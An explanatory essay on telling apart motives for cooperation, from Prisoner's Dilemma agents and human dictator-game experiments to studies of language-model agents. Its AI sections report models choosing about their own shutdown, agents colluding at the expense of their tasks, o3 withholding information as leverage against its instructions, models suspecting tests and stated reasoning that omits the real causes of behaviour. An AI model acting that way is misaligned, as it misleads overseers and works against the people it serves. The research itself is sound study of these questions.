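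By-product cooperation may not stay free of conflict. Bshary and colleagues argue that it is inherently stable in theory but tends to change in nature. If some partners provide slightly larger by-products than others, individuals benefit from choosing among them. Partners then benefit from investing in being chosen, and the choosers have to check that the investment continues. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, conflict can instead decline, because animals that live together for a long time come to depend on one another's survival, which makes some of the help they give worthwhile even if it isn't returned. Bshary and colleagues therefore expect most helping in nature to involve an intermediate level of conflict.

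The software company could go through the same change. If it starts choosing shared software by how quickly other users repair it, those users gain a reason to fix faults that don't affect them. They also gain a reason to claim repairs they haven't made, so the company has to start checking their claims.

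## What an observer can infer from cooperative behaviour

A company can check whether another firm repaired software they both use. It is harder to tell why the firm did it, because agents with very different utility functions would make the same repair. The reason matters to anyone who depends on the help. A firm that repairs faults because it uses the software itself will stop when it switches to other software, while a firm that wants a favour in return will stop when it can no longer get one.

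### Four agents that make the same choice

Suppose an observer sees A and B both cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma from our running example. Every agent in the table would cooperate here. Only the repetition agent expects to meet B again. As in the earlier example, it faces an 80% chance of another round and permanent retaliation if it defects.

| Agent | What it maximises | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
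|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | its own points plus 0.7 times B's | 5.1 | 5 |
| Bonus | its own points plus 2.1 for the act of cooperating | 5.1 | 5 |
| Private gain | its own points, including 2.1 that it happens to get by cooperating | 5.1 | 5 |
| Repetition | its own points over all rounds | 15 | 9 |

The observer sees only A's choice, not A's private gain or what A expects. To learn more, the observer can change the situation and see whether A still cooperates.

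| Change | Caring | Bonus | Private gain | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide A's choice from B and everyone else | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | defects |
| Announce that this is the last round | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | defects |
| Remove the private gain | cooperates | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| Raise the cost of cooperating by 1 point | defects | defects | defects | cooperates |
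| Replace B with a program that plays the same way but whose points go to nobody | defects | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |

Each agent responds differently to the five changes, so an observer who makes all five can tell the four agents apart. Replacing B is the only change that singles out the caring agent, because that agent cooperates only if somebody benefits. The bonus agent responds only to the higher cost.

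Raising only the number of points A gives up to cooperate gives a misleading result. If A gives up 1 more point each round, the repetition agent still cooperates, because it expects 10 points from cooperating and 9 from defecting, but the other three agents stop. An observer who took willingness to give up more points as a sign of concern would pick the one agent that expects a return. Raising B's gain as well helps, because if A gives up 1 more point and B gains 2 more, the caring agent cooperates again while the bonus agent still defects.

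These tests assume that A has only one motive. A selfish agent may cooperate both because it gains privately and because it expects to meet B again. If either reason is enough by itself, the agent will keep cooperating until the observer removes both at once. A must also believe what the observer tells it. If the observer hides A's choice from B but A suspects that somebody is still watching, A's continued cooperation proves little.

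### What one setting cannot reveal

Watching for longer doesn't replace these changes. Suppose the observer sees A cooperate with a cooperating B a million times, and has ruled out any later return. If A's utility function can include a weight w on B's points, a bonus k and a private gain g, the million choices establish only that

3w + k + g ≥ 2.

The caring agent satisfies this condition with w = 0.7, the bonus agent with k = 2.1, and a third agent with w = 0.3, k = 0.6 and g = 0.6. A's mistakes would not help an observer tell which of the three it is. If agents slip more often when less is at stake, all three would slip equally often, because the left-hand side is 2.1 for each. Seeing A cooperate with a defector adds no information either, because that requires 4w + k + g to be at least 1, which is true of any agent that satisfies the first condition with a w of zero or more.

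An observer may also not know what an agent believes. A selfish agent that wrongly thinks B will retaliate behaves like a caring one, and an agent that has misunderstood the payoffs may do so too. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, give the example of language models that give up some credits so that other models receive more. This alone is not evidence that the models care about one another, because each might expect something in return.

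Philosophers separate these cases by asking what an agent wants for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* calls such a desire ultimate, and calls a desire instrumental if the agent has it only because it expects acting on it to bring something else it wants. For example, someone who wants an espresso and believes the best one is on Main Street forms an instrumental desire to go there. On the usual philosophical account, altruism requires an ultimate desire for another's well-being. Social scientists often use looser definitions. "Behavioural altruism" ignores the agent's psychology, and "preference altruism" includes a desire to help that is only a means to pleasure or money.

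Behaviour also doesn't show where a desire came from. The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz argue that an ultimate desire for others' well-being counts as altruistic even if an organism acquired it through rewards, though they call this altruism "non-classical".

### Changing the situation to study human motives

In 1981 the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues published an experiment that removed one private gain from helping. Participants watched a woman called Elaine receive what they believed were electric shocks, and could offer to take her place. Someone might offer only to end their own distress at watching, so the experimenters told some participants that if they didn't swap they could stop watching, and others that they would have to watch eight more shocks. Themantic Education's *Key Theory & Studies* gives the share who offered to swap.

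| | Could stop watching | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| High empathy | 91% | 82% |
| Low empathy | 18% | just over 60% |

People with little empathy mostly left when they could, as one would expect if they had been helping to relieve their own distress. People with high empathy stayed and helped. Each group had only 11 people, so the gap between 82% and 91% is a single person, but the fall to 18% is too large to dismiss. The design rules out only one selfish motive, which is helping to escape the distress of watching the shocks. People who left would still remember the shocks, so somebody who felt for Elaine might have helped to avoid feeling guilty later.

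Dana, Weber and Kuang (2006), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested whether people who act generously care about the result. They used a dictator game, in which one person divides money and the other has no say. The dictator could take $6 and leave the receiver $1, or choose $5 for each. Spiekermann (2013) reports in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* that 74% chose the equal split. A dictator who does so gives up $1 and the receiver gains $4, so a weight of 1/4 on the receiver's money is enough to explain the choice.

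In another version, the dictator still chose between $6 and $5, but chance determined, with equal odds, which choice gave the receiver $5 and which gave $1. The dictator could click a button to find out for free. Someone with weight w who chooses without looking does best by taking the $6, which is worth 6 + 3w on average. Someone who looks first can take the $5 when that gives the receiver more and the $6 otherwise, which is worth 5.5 + 5w on average. Looking is better whenever w is above 1/4. So if people split the money equally out of concern for the receiver, the same concern would lead them to click the button.

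Only 56% of dictators clicked the button to see what the recipient would get. Of the 44% who didn't, 86% took the $6. Dana and colleagues conclude that many people had behaved fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the finding with a double-blind experiment, which makes it less likely that the dictators were simply trying to impress the experimenters.

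Spiekermann suggests, more charitably, that some people may think fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know it will help, and that uncertainty makes a selfish choice acceptable. Their preference for fairness would then be real but narrower than it looked. Both explanations fit the data, and both count against a utility function that depends only on who ends up with how much, because someone with such a function who cared enough to share would have looked at what the other person would get.

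Hiding the amount available also changes how much some people give. Axel Ockenfels and Peter Werner had 701 members of the public play a dictator game through a German newspaper's website, with either €1,000 or €3,000 to divide. When receivers would not learn the total, 7.6% of dictators with €3,000 gave exactly €500, half of the smaller sum, compared with 2.6% when receivers would learn it. Earlier researchers had looked for this behaviour in games where the receiver can refuse an offer, but in those games people might make the same offers either to look fair or to avoid a refusal. Receivers in a dictator game cannot refuse, which leaves only the wish to look fair as an explanation.

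### Cooperation with a black box

Researchers have long treated contributions to public goods games as evidence that people care about others. In 2013 the biologists Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West tested this with 236 participants, according to Live Science. Some could put money into a "black box" that returned an amount to them, but didn't know they were playing a public goods game with real partners. They contributed about as much as people who knew they were in a group.

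People who don't know they have partners can't be contributing out of concern for them. Burton-Chellew and West argue that many players don't know at first how to earn the most. In the four-agent game described earlier, a contributor gets back half of each point they put in, plus a share of what the others put in. Someone who sees only the total has to play many rounds to discover that contributing loses money. This would also explain why contributions usually fall as a game goes on, a pattern that other researchers attribute to cooperators who give up when their partners contribute little. *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* recommends the black-box method for separating the two explanations, because players who don't know they have partners can learn from their payoffs but can't respond to anyone.

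In another version of the game, contributions fell when Burton-Chellew and West showed players how much their contributions benefited the rest of the group. If concern for others had been the main motive, this information should have raised contributions. Envy may explain the drop, since players who see others' earnings also learn who is ahead of them.

Two later studies support the idea that players learn from their payoffs. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, compared the two explanations across 237 published games. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, ran an experiment with 616 people in Switzerland that separated information about partners' choices from information about a player's own payoffs. Contributions fell mainly in response to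 payoff information, and more than half of the players admitted to selfish motives.

In reply to the 2013 experiment, the economist Colin Camerer (2013) argues in *Experimental, cultural, and neural evidence of deliberate prosociality* that evidence from other experiments, different cultures and the brain shows people to be prosocial rather than mistaken. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some players which strategies earn the most for an individual and for the group. This made no significant difference to contributions, although it should have if players gave only because they had not worked out the best strategy.

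Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, trained players more thoroughly and then had them play with people or with computers. This comparison is close to replacing B with a program in the table of changes. Players contributed significantly more with people, as one would expect if they cared about somebody's payoff. They also contributed when playing with computers, which Wang and colleagues attribute to social norms.

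Two critical letters followed. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, object that substantial cooperation with computers is a sign of confusion, and that nobody can tell whether the training worked without a comparison group. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that 74% of the trained players in one of the experiments did not recognise that the contribution that earns a player most is the same whatever the others contribute. By Wang and colleagues' measure, at most 4% had misunderstood the game. Strømland and colleagues suggest that some players think their contribution can influence what others do in the same round, a belief that would make a selfish player contribute.

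In *Reply to Strømland et al*, Wang and colleagues argue that experimenters should minimise confusion, not use it to explain cooperation. But the two sides' results are compatible. People contribute in the black box, where they don't know about their partners, so contributions alone are poor evidence of concern for partners. Players who do know about their partners may still contribute for different reasons, because different motives can produce the same average contribution. The extra contributions people make to human partners are better evidence of concern, but they are only part of the total.

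### Perrault and Wilder's causal diagram

Language models raise the same problem, and it is also unclear which other agents a model would count as itself, because developers can copy a model, split it into several running versions or train it further. Perrault and Wilder discuss a 2026 security incident in which OpenAI's agents worked together, sometimes at the expense of their own tasks. The agents may have valued the group's success for its own sake, or had goals that similar agents would also advance. As near-copies, they may also just have found it easy to guess one another's moves. Conflicting rewards would help distinguish the first two explanations, because an agent that values its group should still help a copy, while one that helps because they share a goal should stop.

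Perrault and Wilder draw the possible causes of cooperative behaviour as a diagram, with arrows from causes to effects. A model's actions follow from its utility, which has two parts. The self-regarding part depends on direct benefits, such as credits the model receives, and on instrumental benefits, such as a favour another model may return. The other-regarding part is the value the model places on another model's success for its own sake. The model's beliefs about the other model affect both the instrumental benefits and the other-regarding part, since a similar partner might be more useful, more worth caring about, or both.

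Researchers can change the payoffs, the conditions that make cooperation useful, or what they tell the model about its counterpart. Perrault and Wilder describe four ways to use these changes.

| What the researcher does | Informative result | What it suggests | What the researcher must assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes whether cooperation can bring a later return | behaviour changes | some cooperation is instrumental | concern for the counterpart stays the same |
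| Uses rewards that have little later use | the model still gives them up for its counterpart | the model cares about the counterpart | the rewards really have little instrumental value |
| Changes the counterpart's description but not its usefulness | behaviour changes | the model cares about some counterparts more than others | both counterparts are equally useful |
| Changes the counterpart's usefulness | behaviour stays the same | cooperation is not instrumental | changes in usefulness and in concern do not cancel out |

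If a model treats two equally useful counterparts alike, it may care about neither or about both equally, so the result doesn't show whether it cares. If it treats a more useful counterpart better, usefulness may be the reason, but describing that counterpart as more useful may also have made the model care more about it. Perrault and Wilder therefore recommend combining tests that rest on different assumptions.

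### A simulated economy of credits

To try out the method, Perrault and Wilder told models that they were running on a platform where they earned credits for completing tasks. Each model paid 10 credits per round for its computing power, and the platform would shut it down for good if its balance fell below zero. The model chose between two packages of work, each of which set the tasks or pay for itself and for another model. Four kinds of choice measured different things:

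- **Credits.** The model could give its counterpart 40 credits or take some number for itself. The number at which it was equally likely to choose either, divided by 40, is in effect the weight w.
- **Its own shutdown.** With a balance of 9, the model could earn 1 credit and survive, or earn nothing and let its counterpart have 10,000.
- **Its counterpart's shutdown.** The model could earn 100 credits and let its counterpart run out, or earn nothing and give its counterpart the 1 credit it needed to survive.
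- **Tasks.** With pay equal, the model could give up some work it preferred so that its counterpart got more of the work the model preferred.

The tasks apply the idea of less useful rewards, because a pleasant task is of little use to anyone afterwards, whereas a model might use credits for its later plans. GPT Sol 5.6, for example, preferred labelling data to tutoring, while Claude Fable 5.1 preferred a varied mixture of tasks.

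Perrault and Wilder described the counterpart in seven ways. In two of the descriptions, it had the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the same text in its memory as the model. These two differed only in the term for the counterpart, which was the model's "own continuation" in one and a "fork" in the other. In the other five, the counterpart had a different history, different weights, similar goals, similar capabilities, or a habit of spending most of its spare credits on video games.

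In the baseline condition, the counterpart would not learn what the model had chosen. In the public condition, later partners could see every model's choices. In the repeated-evaluation condition, the instructions said that the model was in a simulated evaluation used for training, and that its reward was the average number of credits it earned over many runs. This condition was meant to favour models that cooperate with copies of themselves, whose behaviour they can predict.

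The table summarises what GPT Sol 5.6 (from OpenAI), GLM 5.3 (from the Chinese company Z.ai) and Claude Fable 5.1 (from Anthropic) did.

| Condition | GPT Sol 5.6 | GLM 5.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | counts the credits of a continuation, a fork or a model with similar goals as fully as its own, and others' credits less | shows some concern to prevent any counterpart's shutdown | counts nearly every counterpart's credits as fully as its own |
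| Public | gives more credits and preferred tasks, but makes similar choices about shutdown | gives more credits and preferred tasks to less similar models | changes little |
| Repeated evaluation | gives much less, with exceptions mainly for its continuation | gives less to every counterpart | favours the credits of its own copies |

### What the choices suggest about each model

GPT Sol 5.6 often accepted its own shutdown so that a "continuation" could have 10,000 credits, but almost never did so for a "fork". The counterpart was equally useful under either description, so Perrault and Wilder conclude that the difference came from concern rather than expected benefits. The model also gave up preferred tasks most often for a continuation, though only about half the time.

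GPT Sol 5.6 did not always protect counterparts it showed concern for. It frequently let its continuation shut down to earn 100 credits for itself, as an agent would if it cared only about the pair's total. It also did this to a model with similar capabilities, which fits that explanation less well. When its choices were public, it gave more to counterparts it did not regard as close, so Perrault and Wilder attribute much of its cooperation with them to the hope of getting something back later.

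The model's generosity to a continuation may not be concern for another agent. The word "continuation" may lead the model to treat the counterpart as its own future, in which case giving it credits is closer to saving money than to charity. The experiment shows that the model responds to closeness, but it doesn't settle where the self ends, which someone has to decide before using the diagram to separate self-regarding from other-regarding utility.

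GLM 5.3 behaved similarly. It prevented its counterpart's shutdown at roughly the same rate whether or not its choices were public, which suggests concern, but it was more generous with credits and tasks when others could see its choices. The model therefore seems to have had both motives, each affecting different choices.

Claude Fable 5.1 accepted its own shutdown for a counterpart's benefit, refused to let counterparts shut down, and nearly always gave up work it preferred. Unlike an agent that adds up credits, it would not trade a counterpart's survival for 100 credits. Making its choices public had little effect, so Perrault and Wilder conclude that most of its cooperation was not instrumental. One result in the public condition is very uncertain because the model refused to answer 43 of 48 requests about giving up its own existence for its continuation.

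The exception was the counterpart that played video games, which Fable was more willing to let shut down. Perrault and Wilder note that this difference remained under public choices and repeated evaluation. Fable may have cared less about this counterpart. It may also have wanted credits to be put to good use, and helped other models partly because it expected them to spend credits well. Help given for that reason would be a means to an end, even though Fable expected nothing back for itself. Testing a counterpart that could not spend credits would help separate these explanations.

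In the repeated evaluation, Fable valued its copies' credits above other models' and became more willing to let a copy be shut down in exchange for credits. Perrault and Wilder interpret this as an attempt to raise the total for models that would make the same choices. GPT Sol 5.6 and GLM 5.3 mostly took more credits for themselves. These results are weaker evidence about motives than those from the public condition, because the instructions told the models what their reward was as well as making cooperation between copies more useful. A model that took the credits may only have been following the stated goal.

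### When stated reasons do not match behaviour

A simpler method would be to read the models' explanations. To test how much this would have revealed, Perrault and Wilder had GPT 5.6 Sol search the responses for two motives: concern for reputation when choices were public, and disapproval of the counterpart that played video games. They then calculated how much of each change in behaviour came from responses that mentioned the relevant motive. They agreed with GPT 5.6 Sol's labels on 90% of the 50 examples they checked by hand.

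GLM 5.3's full reasoning is available, and in most settings the responses that named the motive accounted for most of the change in its behaviour. But GLM also treated the video-game player differently when allocating tasks, and its reasoning did not clearly mention the games as the cause. GPT Sol 5.6's reasoning contained almost no mention of several changes in its behaviour. Fable's explanations were more informative but also missed some changes. OpenAI and Anthropic release only summaries of these two models' reasoning, so the missing motives may appear in the full text.

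The models also sometimes wrote that they might be in a test. Perrault and Wilder examined 400 responses from each.

| | Baseline | Public | Repeated evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 5% | 29% |

GPT Sol 5.6 mentioned that it might be in a test in only 4 of its 400 responses, but the instructions in the repeated evaluation told every model that it was in one. A model that doesn't mention the test may therefore still have noticed it, and Perrault and Wilder treat these percentages as minimums.

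A model that suspects a test may choose what it thinks the testers want to see. Perrault and Wilder expect capable models to recognise their environment as artificial. They also warn that small changes in framing can greatly alter how current models behave, so the results may not predict what the same models would do elsewhere. Whether the models want credits is also unclear, though all three preferred more to fewer. Perrault and Wilder present the experiment mainly as a method for future models, which they expect developers to train to have more stable dispositions. They add that behaviour based on a guess about what others expect still matters, because a model could act on the same guess when the consequences are real.

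### Labelling models from behaviour alone

*The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (Li, Jia and Zhao, 2025) sorts language models into types without changing their incentives in this way. In each simulation, 225 copies of one model lived in nine city blocks and could move between them. An agent was best off in a half-full block. Li and colleagues classified each move by whether the agent gained or lost and whether the population as a whole gained or lost. They called Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models "Altruistic Optimizers", and o1-mini, o3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B "Adaptive Egoists".

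When the agents had no message board, 54% of Gemini's moves helped the population without raising the mover's own utility, while 55% of o3-mini's harmed the population without lowering it for the mover. The instructions told agents to consider both their own utility and the population's total, and let them decide how to balance the two, so a model that made sacrifices may have cared about the others or may have read the instructions as a request to raise the total.

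The classification also doesn't show how much an agent must care about others to make a move. Suppose an agent leaves a block that is 60% full for one that is 40% full. By Li and colleagues' formula, its utility falls from 0.90 to 0.84, while the other residents of the two blocks gain 1.38 in total. This counts as an altruistic sacrifice, but an agent that gave the others' utility a weight of just 0.05 would make the move, as would one that valued everyone equally.

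A label can differ greatly from an agent's behaviour, as Qwen2.5-7B shows. Without the message board, none of its moves counted as egoistic. A third harmed both the agent and the population, which is hard to explain as self-interest and may just reflect poor reasoning. Li and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro interpret the agents' explanations, but these cannot establish why the agents acted as they did if they sometimes omit the real cause.

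The results show that models behave differently under the same instructions, and that a message board changed how some of them behaved. The label "altruistic" can be accurate if it means only that an action benefits others and leaves the agent worse off. Li and colleagues also call the altruism inherent, and that claim would require evidence that the altruism persists when incentives and instructions change.

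### Help that costs the helper nothing

An observer can also narrow down the explanations by testing whether agents help when they lose nothing by it. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of a model tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. An agent could send a piece without losing it, paying for the message or using up its turn. The researchers instructed every agent to maximise the group's revenue. In this setup, a selfish agent has no direct reason to refuse, and an agent that puts any positive weight on others' payoffs has a reason to help.

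Eight models from 2025 still performed very differently. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many tasks as a program that always asked, answered and submitted promptly, while the less capable o3-mini completed 50%. Poor results could mean that agents refused to help or that they handled the tasks badly. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated the requests in one version and the replies in another. The table gives tasks completed as a percentage of the program's total.

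| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

The o3 agents did almost as well as the program when the system answered every request for them, which shows that they were able to ask for information and submit tasks. They did badly when they had to decide whether to answer. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini withheld information. GPT-4.1-mini did badly in every version, which suggests that it lacked the ability to do the task.

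The conclusion is less certain for o3-mini. When nothing was automated, its agents answered 95% of requests truthfully, which would be unlikely if they were trying to withhold information. Its results got much worse only when the system requested every missing piece in every round. The agents may have had trouble keeping up with so many messages.

The evidence about o3 is stronger because its private reasoning supports the same conclusion. In 39% of its recorded thoughts, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and one agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never reasoned like this. The agents interacted for 20 rounds, so o3 may have expected to get more by trading information than by giving it away. That would be instrumental reasoning, although the game's rules did not reward it and it went against the instruction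 to maximise the group's revenue.

Yadav and colleagues then paid agents a bonus of $1,000 for each piece they sent, a tenth of the value of a task. The number of tasks o3 completed rose from 34 to about 100. A selfish agent that was indifferent to others' revenue would respond like this, but so might one that mildly wanted others to do badly. If each of the four pieces adds a quarter of a task's $10,000 to another agent's revenue, the bonus makes sending worthwhile for any agent whose weight on others' revenue is above −0.4. A smaller bonus would distinguish the two kinds of agent, because even one dollar should persuade an indifferent one.

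Explicit instructions also helped, even without the bonus. When Yadav and colleagues told o3 to ask for what it needed, send what others asked for, and submit at once, it completed 83% more tasks than before, although sending information still earned it nothing. Some of its failure to help therefore came from how it had interpreted the instruction to cooperate, and changing its incentives would not have revealed this.

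## What happens when the incentives change

Researchers sometimes change an agent's incentives to find out why it cooperates. Incentives also change outside tests, when prices rise, sensors wear out, new partners arrive or developers train agents for new tasks. Whether cooperation continues depends on what has changed and on the form of the term added to the agent's utility function.

### Larger stakes

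Suppose every payoff in the running Prisoner's Dilemma triples, so that T = 15, R = 9, P = 3 and S = 0. A now gives up 6 points by cooperating with a cooperator, and B gains 9, so A still needs a weight of 6/9 = 2/3. The guilt coefficient A needs stays at 0.4 because it is also a ratio of differences between payoffs. The contracts that Willis and colleagues propose still work too, because each agent gives away a fixed proportion of its reward.

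A fixed bonus of 2 was enough to make A cooperate in the original game, but it fails now because A needs 6. Even against a defector, A loses 3 points by cooperating, which is more than the bonus, so defecting is dominant again. If every payoff instead shrank to a tenth of its original value, the bonus would be ten times larger than necessary, and A would be willing to give up almost 2 points to bring B 0.3.

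A private gain of 2.1 points, by contrast, is part of the material payoff, so it triples to 6.3 along with the other payoffs, and A keeps cooperating.

All of this assumes that both agents' payoffs change together. If only A's triple, A gives up 6 points to bring B 3 and would need a weight of 2 to cooperate. Whether A should still cooperate depends on why the payoffs changed. If A's points are now worth three times as much, the pair's total is highest when A defects and B cooperates. That total is 15, against 12 for mutual cooperation, so an agent with w = 1 is right to defect. If someone has only started recording A's payoffs in a smaller unit, the designer has to triple A's weight to keep its behaviour the same.

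### A stronger temptation

Now suppose that only the temptation T rises, from 5 to 5.8. To cooperate with a cooperator, an agent needs

w ≥ (5.8 − 3)/(3 − 0) = 0.93.

An agent built with w = 0.7 values mutual cooperation at 5.1 and defecting against a cooperator at 5.8, so it defects if the other agent cooperates. It would still cooperate with a defector, so two such agents are now playing Chicken. One may end with 5.8 points and the other with none, even though their utility functions have not changed.

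A weight of 1 is still enough after this change. The required weight, (T − R)/(R − S), stays below 1 as long as 2R is greater than T + S, which is also the condition for mutual cooperation to have the highest total. If T rose to 7, one-sided defection would give the pair 7 points instead of 6, so an agent with w = 1 would defect against a cooperator.

At w = 1 every agent maximises the total payoff, so in any game the outcome with the highest total is an equilibrium, but it may not be the only one. Suppose each agent's payoff for mutual defection rises from 1 to 2.6. The pair's total is then 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 5.2 if neither does. If both defect, an agent that switches alone lowers the total from 5.2 to 5, so mutual defection is also an equilibrium. Agents already cooperating when the payoff rose have no reason to stop, but agents that start out defecting may never switch.

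A guilt coefficient of 0.5 also keeps mutual cooperation an equilibrium at T = 5.8, where the minimum is 0.48. But an agent with this coefficient and no envy now has to be 91% sure that its partner will cooperate before it does so itself, up from 67%.

### An incentive that follows the payoffs

Instead of choosing a number that will suit future payoffs, a designer can make the incentive depend on the payoffs themselves. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, propose a method for learning agents called DRIVE, which works in three steps:

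1. After each move, an agent checks whether things have gone at least as well as it expected. If so, it tells its neighbours what reward it has just received.
2. Each neighbour subtracts that number from its own average reward in the current stage of training, and sends back the difference.
3. The agent adds the lowest difference it receives to its own reward. Each neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it has sent from its own.

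Suppose A has been defecting for some time against a cooperating B. A reports 5 points, and B, whose average is 0, sends back the difference, −5. A's reward becomes 0 and B's becomes 5. When both agents cooperate or both defect, the difference settles at zero and their rewards are unchanged. The table shows the rewards the agents learn from, with A's first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
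| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |
| A defects | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |

The exchange swaps T and S. If B cooperates, A now earns 3 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. If B defects, A earns 5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Altmann and colleagues prove that cooperation is dominant with these two comparisons, R > S and T > P. Both inequalities hold in every Prisoner's Dilemma, including the one with T = 5.8, and the designer has no coefficient to set.

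The swap is complete only after the defector has exploited its partner for a long time. A defector that follows the rules ends up with its partner's average reward, so if B had been earning 3 points a round until A defected, A would get just under 3 for its first defection, almost as much as for cooperating.

Altmann and colleagues also prove that DRIVE keeps working when rewards change during training, as long as the change multiplies every agent's rewards by the same positive number and adds the same amount to each. The proof doesn't cover, for example, a sensor that cuts off high readings or a change that depends on the state of the game.

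A greater weakness is that DRIVE relies on agents to report their rewards honestly. In the two-agent game, a defector that doesn't report its reward keeps its 5 points. Altmann and colleagues reply that a silent agent also misses adjustments in its favour, but a selfish agent could avoid that loss by staying silent only after exploiting someone. B could also cheat by claiming a lower average than it has and collecting the difference from A. Larger groups are safer in one respect, because a single honest neighbour is enough to penalise a defector that reports its reward. The method cannot penalise an agent that always defects and never reports. DRIVE therefore suits a designer who controls how all the agents learn, and is less suitable for agents with separate owners.

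### How fixed incentives compared

Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a version of Harvest with 12 agents, and the Coin game with two or four agents. In the Coin game, each agent has a colour and earns 1 point for any coin it picks up, but when it takes a coin of another agent's colour, that agent loses 2 points. Training lasted 4,000 epochs of ten games each, and the researchers multiplied all rewards by a number that changed on one of four schedules.

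| Schedule | Multiplier | What it might represent |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | rises from 1 to 5 | increasing demand |
| Decay | falls from 1 to about 0.02 | a sensor wearing out |
| Steps | starts at 10 and rises by 1 every 1,000 epochs | a move from simulation to the real world |
| Damped wave | swings between 0 and a shrinking maximum | irregular human feedback |

The first three schedules had no significant effect on DRIVE. Under the damped wave, cooperation dipped whenever the multiplier neared zero, because all outcomes were then worth nearly the same, but it soon recovered.

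The other methods did worse. In Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE), agents reward each other with tokens of a fixed value x. MATE had matched DRIVE in the Coin game and Harvest while the rewards were constant. Once they changed, it held up only in Harvest under steady growth, and in some cases it did worse than agents with no added incentive. The payoffs explain why. Under MATE, two cooperators get R + 2x each, a lone cooperator gets S + x and a lone defector gets T − x, so cooperation requires

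x ≥ max(P − S, (T − R)/3).

In the running game, the token must be worth at least 1 point. That minimum stays the same when T rises to 5.8, but it rises to 3 when all payoffs triple. A token worth slightly more than 1 therefore still works when T rises to 5.8, although a weight of 0.7 fails, but it stops working when all payoffs triple, while the weight still works.

Learning to Incentivize Others, in which agents learn how large an incentive to give one another, maintained cooperation under all four schedules in the four-agent Coin game, but its cooperation declined significantly in the other games. Altmann and colleagues point out that the incentives it learns are tied to the size of the rewards. The incentives were also capped. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent could give at most 3 points, and the recipient initially lost 1 point by cooperating, so once the rewards had more than tripled,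 no permitted incentive was large enough. The cap can't explain any loss of cooperation when rewards shrank.

Inequity aversion, the guilt and envy terms that Hughes and colleagues tested, failed in the Prisoner's Dilemma even before the rewards changed. The payoffs were T = 0, R = −1, P = −2 and S = −3, and the guilt coefficient was 0.05. A lone defector is 3 points ahead, so guilt lowers its utility from 0 to −0.15, which is still much better than the −1 it would get by cooperating. To remove that advantage, the coefficient would have to be at least (T − R)/(T − S) = 1/3.

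This result is stronger evidence against a coefficient of 0.05 than against guilt itself. Hughes and colleagues had found that 0.05 worked in longer games, where guilt penalises the same lead many times. In the one-shot game, a coefficient of 1/3 or more would make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, even if the payoffs were multiplied. But mutual defection would also remain an equilibrium, so agents that learn by trial and error might still fail to cooperate.

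### New partners

A change of partner can affect an agent's results even when the payoffs stay the same. An agent that meets a selfish partner ends with 0 points whether it puts a weight of 0.7 or 1 on others' points. Agents trained on a shared group reward may have trouble even with well-meaning strangers. Hughes and colleagues argue that such agents overfit to the co-players they trained with.

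One remedy is to make an agent's cooperation depend on what its partner does. Tit-for-tat does this in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but in a game like Coins no single move counts as defecting. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, solve this by training two policies for each agent. One learns from the sum of both players' rewards (equivalent to w = 1), and the other from the agent's own reward.

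The agent starts with the cooperative policy. Whenever its partner deviates from that policy, the agent simulates the rest of the game with and without the deviation to estimate how much the partner gained. It adds up these gains, and when the total passes a threshold, it switches to the selfish policy for just long enough that the partner loses more than it gained. Then it returns to the cooperative policy.

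In the running game, a partner that defects once gains 2 points, and it loses 2 points in each round of mutual defection compared with mutual cooperation. Ignoring any discount, the agent would punish it for two rounds. If the gain were 5 points, the agent would punish it for three. Tit-for-tat can't adjust like this. When T is 5.8 and there is an 80% chance of another round, defecting once against tit-for-tat gains 2.8 points and loses 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, for a net gain of 0.4.

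Lerer and Peysakhovich compared this conditional cooperator with three other strategies in Coins.

| Strategy | Points when it meets itself | Points against a defector, compared with defecting too | What its partner gains by cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Retaliate permanently | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| Conditional cooperator | 63 | −16 | 33 |

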